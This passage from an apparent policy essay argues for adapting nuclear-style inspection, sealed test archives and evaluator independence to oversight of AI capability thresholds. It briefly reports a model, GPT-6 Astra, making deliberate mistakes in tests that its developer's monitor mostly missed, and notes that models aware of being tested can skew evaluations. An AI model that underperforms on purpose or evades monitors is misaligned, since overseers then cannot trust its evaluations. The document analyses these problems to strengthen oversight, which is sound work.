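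In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published another possible reading, a measure of how well their models predict text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. If it consistently gives the right word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The training loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so a lower loss means better predictions.

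OpenAI released its figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR calculated from them that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign". OpenAI released the data without any declaration and METR did the calculation, which is how a good feed should work.

The measure has serious limits. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who published that company's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warned that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Both companies also chose when to publish, and neither release is part of regular reporting. Nobody has established what level of loss indicates that a model can build a weapon or run a laboratory.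 For now, loss is best used as a trigger for closer inspection.

### Tests and investigations after a declaration

Outside tests can check a rating after a developer announces it. OpenAI has used them since GPT-4, and *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes them as a supplement to the company's own assessments.

A recent test supports OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Astra and a newer version had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could do the same to any well-protected company. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, which is modest evidence that OpenAI was right to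 rate its earlier models lower.

The institute's report came three months after OpenAI's rating and confirmed that the model had crossed a threshold, as the company had already declared. Finding an undeclared crossing would be harder. Testers can run the same attack on a model that its developer has rated as safe, but only if the developer has released the model or gives them access to it, so British officials can't test an internal model that nobody has told them about.

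Testing also can't show how a developer made its decision. Investigators would need dated test results, internal messages and interviews to reconstruct that. In July METR proposed outside investigations of incidents in which AI agents act against human intentions, and described the questions investigators should answer and the access they might need. These investigations would resemble the NRC's special inspections of plants. A similar investigation could examine a disputed threshold decision, such as whether OpenAI's models had reached Critical before the Hugging Face break-in.

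EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is especially valuable when the developer disputes a result. If two laboratories run the same test on the same model and get similar scores, the developer and the evaluators can move on to discussing what the scores mean.

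### The argument for copying the nuclear checks

The case for applying the NRC's approach to AI can be set out in four steps.

1. Developers see threshold crossings before anyone else.
2. Declaring a crossing is costly, so developers have a reason to stay silent.
3. Outside checks raise the chance that somebody discovers the silence.
4. Therefore, outside checks make declarations more reliable.

The first premise is true of the raw evidence, since developers have the models and the test results, but it is less true of the crossing. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests showed its recent Mythos models on a new, faster trend of progress, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A developer may be honestly unsure whether the crossing has happened, and it may be wrong.

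This changes the purpose of the checks but doesn't defeat the argument. When a nuclear plant has lost its outside power, an inspector mainly ensures that the operator admits what both of them can see. At an AI company, evaluators may do more good by providing a second interpretation of ambiguous results, so they need expertise as much as the power to embarrass the company.

Models that underperform in tests are a problem for evaluators as well as developers. An evaluator who relied on OpenAI's monitor, which missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes, would probably miss them too. Apollo also says that testing models only in their final form is limited by the models' awareness that they are being tested.

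Evaluators can reduce this risk by using their own methods, which helps more than having someone else review the same score. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests at OpenAI and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Apollo will examine whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

The second premise is too simple, because announcing a powerful model can also benefit its developer. A model so capable that its maker calls it dangerous may impress investors and customers. In the model of the decision to declare, D was the loss from declaring. Let G be the gain from the publicity. If D is 3 and G is 5, announcing a crossing leaves the developer 2 units better off, even if it thinks its AI model is probably below the threshold.

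A penalty for unfounded declarations could correct this. Suppose the penalty is 4, the penalty for a missed crossing is 10, and the chance that somebody discovers a missed crossing is 0.9. The developer then declares only when it thinks the probability of a crossing is above about 0.15. These numbers are illustrative. But the same kind of penalty would delay honest declarations at a company that gained nothing from publicity. Having evaluators publish their own rating of every declared model would be safer, because it would remove much of the benefit of exaggerating without punishing a developer for being cautious.

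A bigger problem for the third premise is that developers write their own thresholds. An evaluator can establish that a model met the written definition, but the developer can change the definition. Because of Anthropic's revisions to its threshold for automated research, an evaluator in August 2026 would have been checking a different promise from an evaluator in March. Checking declarations more closely could also encourage developers to write vaguer thresholds, since a vague threshold is hard to violate.

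The conclusion also requires that being caught be worse for the developer than declaring, a premise the four-step version leaves out. Suppose declaring would delay a release and cost a developer $10 million a day. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would equal the cost of less than two and a half hours of delay. If that fine were the only consequence, a developer facing a longer delay would save money by not declaring, even if it were certain to be caught.

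Reputation, liability and the law could all make being caught worse for developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and would add civil penalties. It might be better still to make declaring less damaging to them. A developer that can keep working under stronger safeguards has much less to lose by declaring than one that must stop.

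Declaring puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage if its rivals stay silent. If Anthropic is the only developer to let in outside evaluators, it risks a report that its model is more dangerous than it thought, while its rivals don't. Nuclear licensees face less of this problem because the duty to declare and the NRC's inspections apply to all of them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. Their letter suggests that many people in the industry would accept limits if their competitors had to accept them too. A rule for all American developers would solve only part of the problem, because it would not cover Chinese companies.

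The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Outside checks should make AI declarations more reliable if the evaluators have their own methods, if someone outside the company has approved the thresholds, and if the developer faces worse consequences for staying silent than for being candid. Without those conditions, evaluators might mainly make the developer's judgement look better supported than it is.

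### The case against a licensing regulator

The MONITOR Act would go further and require a licence for every powerful model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

IFP warns against creating a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a small group of companies, though it does not reject licensing by name. New competitors may be unable to afford the lawyers and lengthy applications that large developers can. A government could also use its approval to reward friendly companies. IFP adds that slowing AI down would delay more advanced systems, which could help cure diseases and raise living standards.

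Licensing could also weaken a developer's sense of responsibility. A licensed company might stop looking for dangers the regulator had missed, much as a shift manager might treat the NRC's silence as agreement. Officials would also need enough skill to judge evidence that even the developers find confusing.

Voluntary checks depend on the goodwill of the companies being checked. If developers needed a licence, the regulator could withhold it from a company that refused access. The NRC's inspectors would probably learn much less if a utility could refuse them access.

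But a government can require access without approving every release. IFP itself wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to place staff in AI companies. It recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 employees. METR, which reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, shows that the government could afford a serious inspection programme.

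Compulsory inspection, with a reserve power to stop a dangerous model, seems a better first step than licensing every release. Inspection would catch undeclared threshold crossings in internal models, which release licensing might miss, and an official's mistake would do less damage. The case for licensing would be stronger if inspectors repeatedly found that developers had misjudged the models they released.

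### What to copy and what to change

The largest gap in the nuclear data link is that a licensee doesn't have to switch it on until it has declared an Alert. A similar system for AI developers should not have this gap. Developers could automatically send a sealed copy of every dangerous-capability test result to an outside archive on the day they produced it, and they could not change the copy afterwards. Nobody would need to monitor the archive, but if a dispute arose, investigators could open it and see when the first worrying score appeared.

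The archive would attract hackers. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, though it believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. The copies should therefore contain scores and dates, not the models or instructions for building weapons.

NRC inspectors keep their observations of an exercise to themselves until the licensee has written its critique. Evaluators of a new model could also write down their own rating, and their reasons, before seeing the developer's. The two sides would then compare ratings and publish any disagreement. This would make evaluators who work in the company's offices less likely to be influenced by its opinion, and it would show whether the developer had overlooked something or left it out.

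Nuclear plants need the NRC's approval before using a new scheme of action levels. Developers could likewise agree on each threshold with an outside body before training a model that might reach it, and keep that definition throughout the model's development. They could make it stricter at any time, but a looser definition would apply only to later models. A badly written threshold would still pass every check, as it can at a nuclear plant, so the outside body should ask which dangerous models the definition would miss.

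Developers could pay for evaluators through a common fund, and CAISI or another public body could assign the evaluators to companies. The industry would still bear the cost, as nuclear licensees do. Evaluators should also move between companies after a fixed period. This could be much shorter than the NRC's ten-year limit, but six weeks is barely enough time to learn how a company works. Evaluators should also disclose their friendships with staff. OpenAI's protocol already includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

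Like nuclear workers, employees of AI companies need a way to speak to evaluators without asking the company first, and protection from retaliation when they do. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report dangers at AI companies. Evaluators could still verify what employees told them before publishing it, but wouldn't have to tell the company who said it.

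Evaluators also need someone outside the company to call, as NRC inspectors can call their regional office. Transluce's agreement lets it take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee, but no further. A better rule would let any embedded evaluator warn a designated government office as soon as the evidence suggested that a model had crossed a threshold without the developer declaring it, even if the assessment was unfinished and the developer disagreed. Some of those warnings would be wrong, so the office would need its own experts to examine the evidence before it restricted a model.
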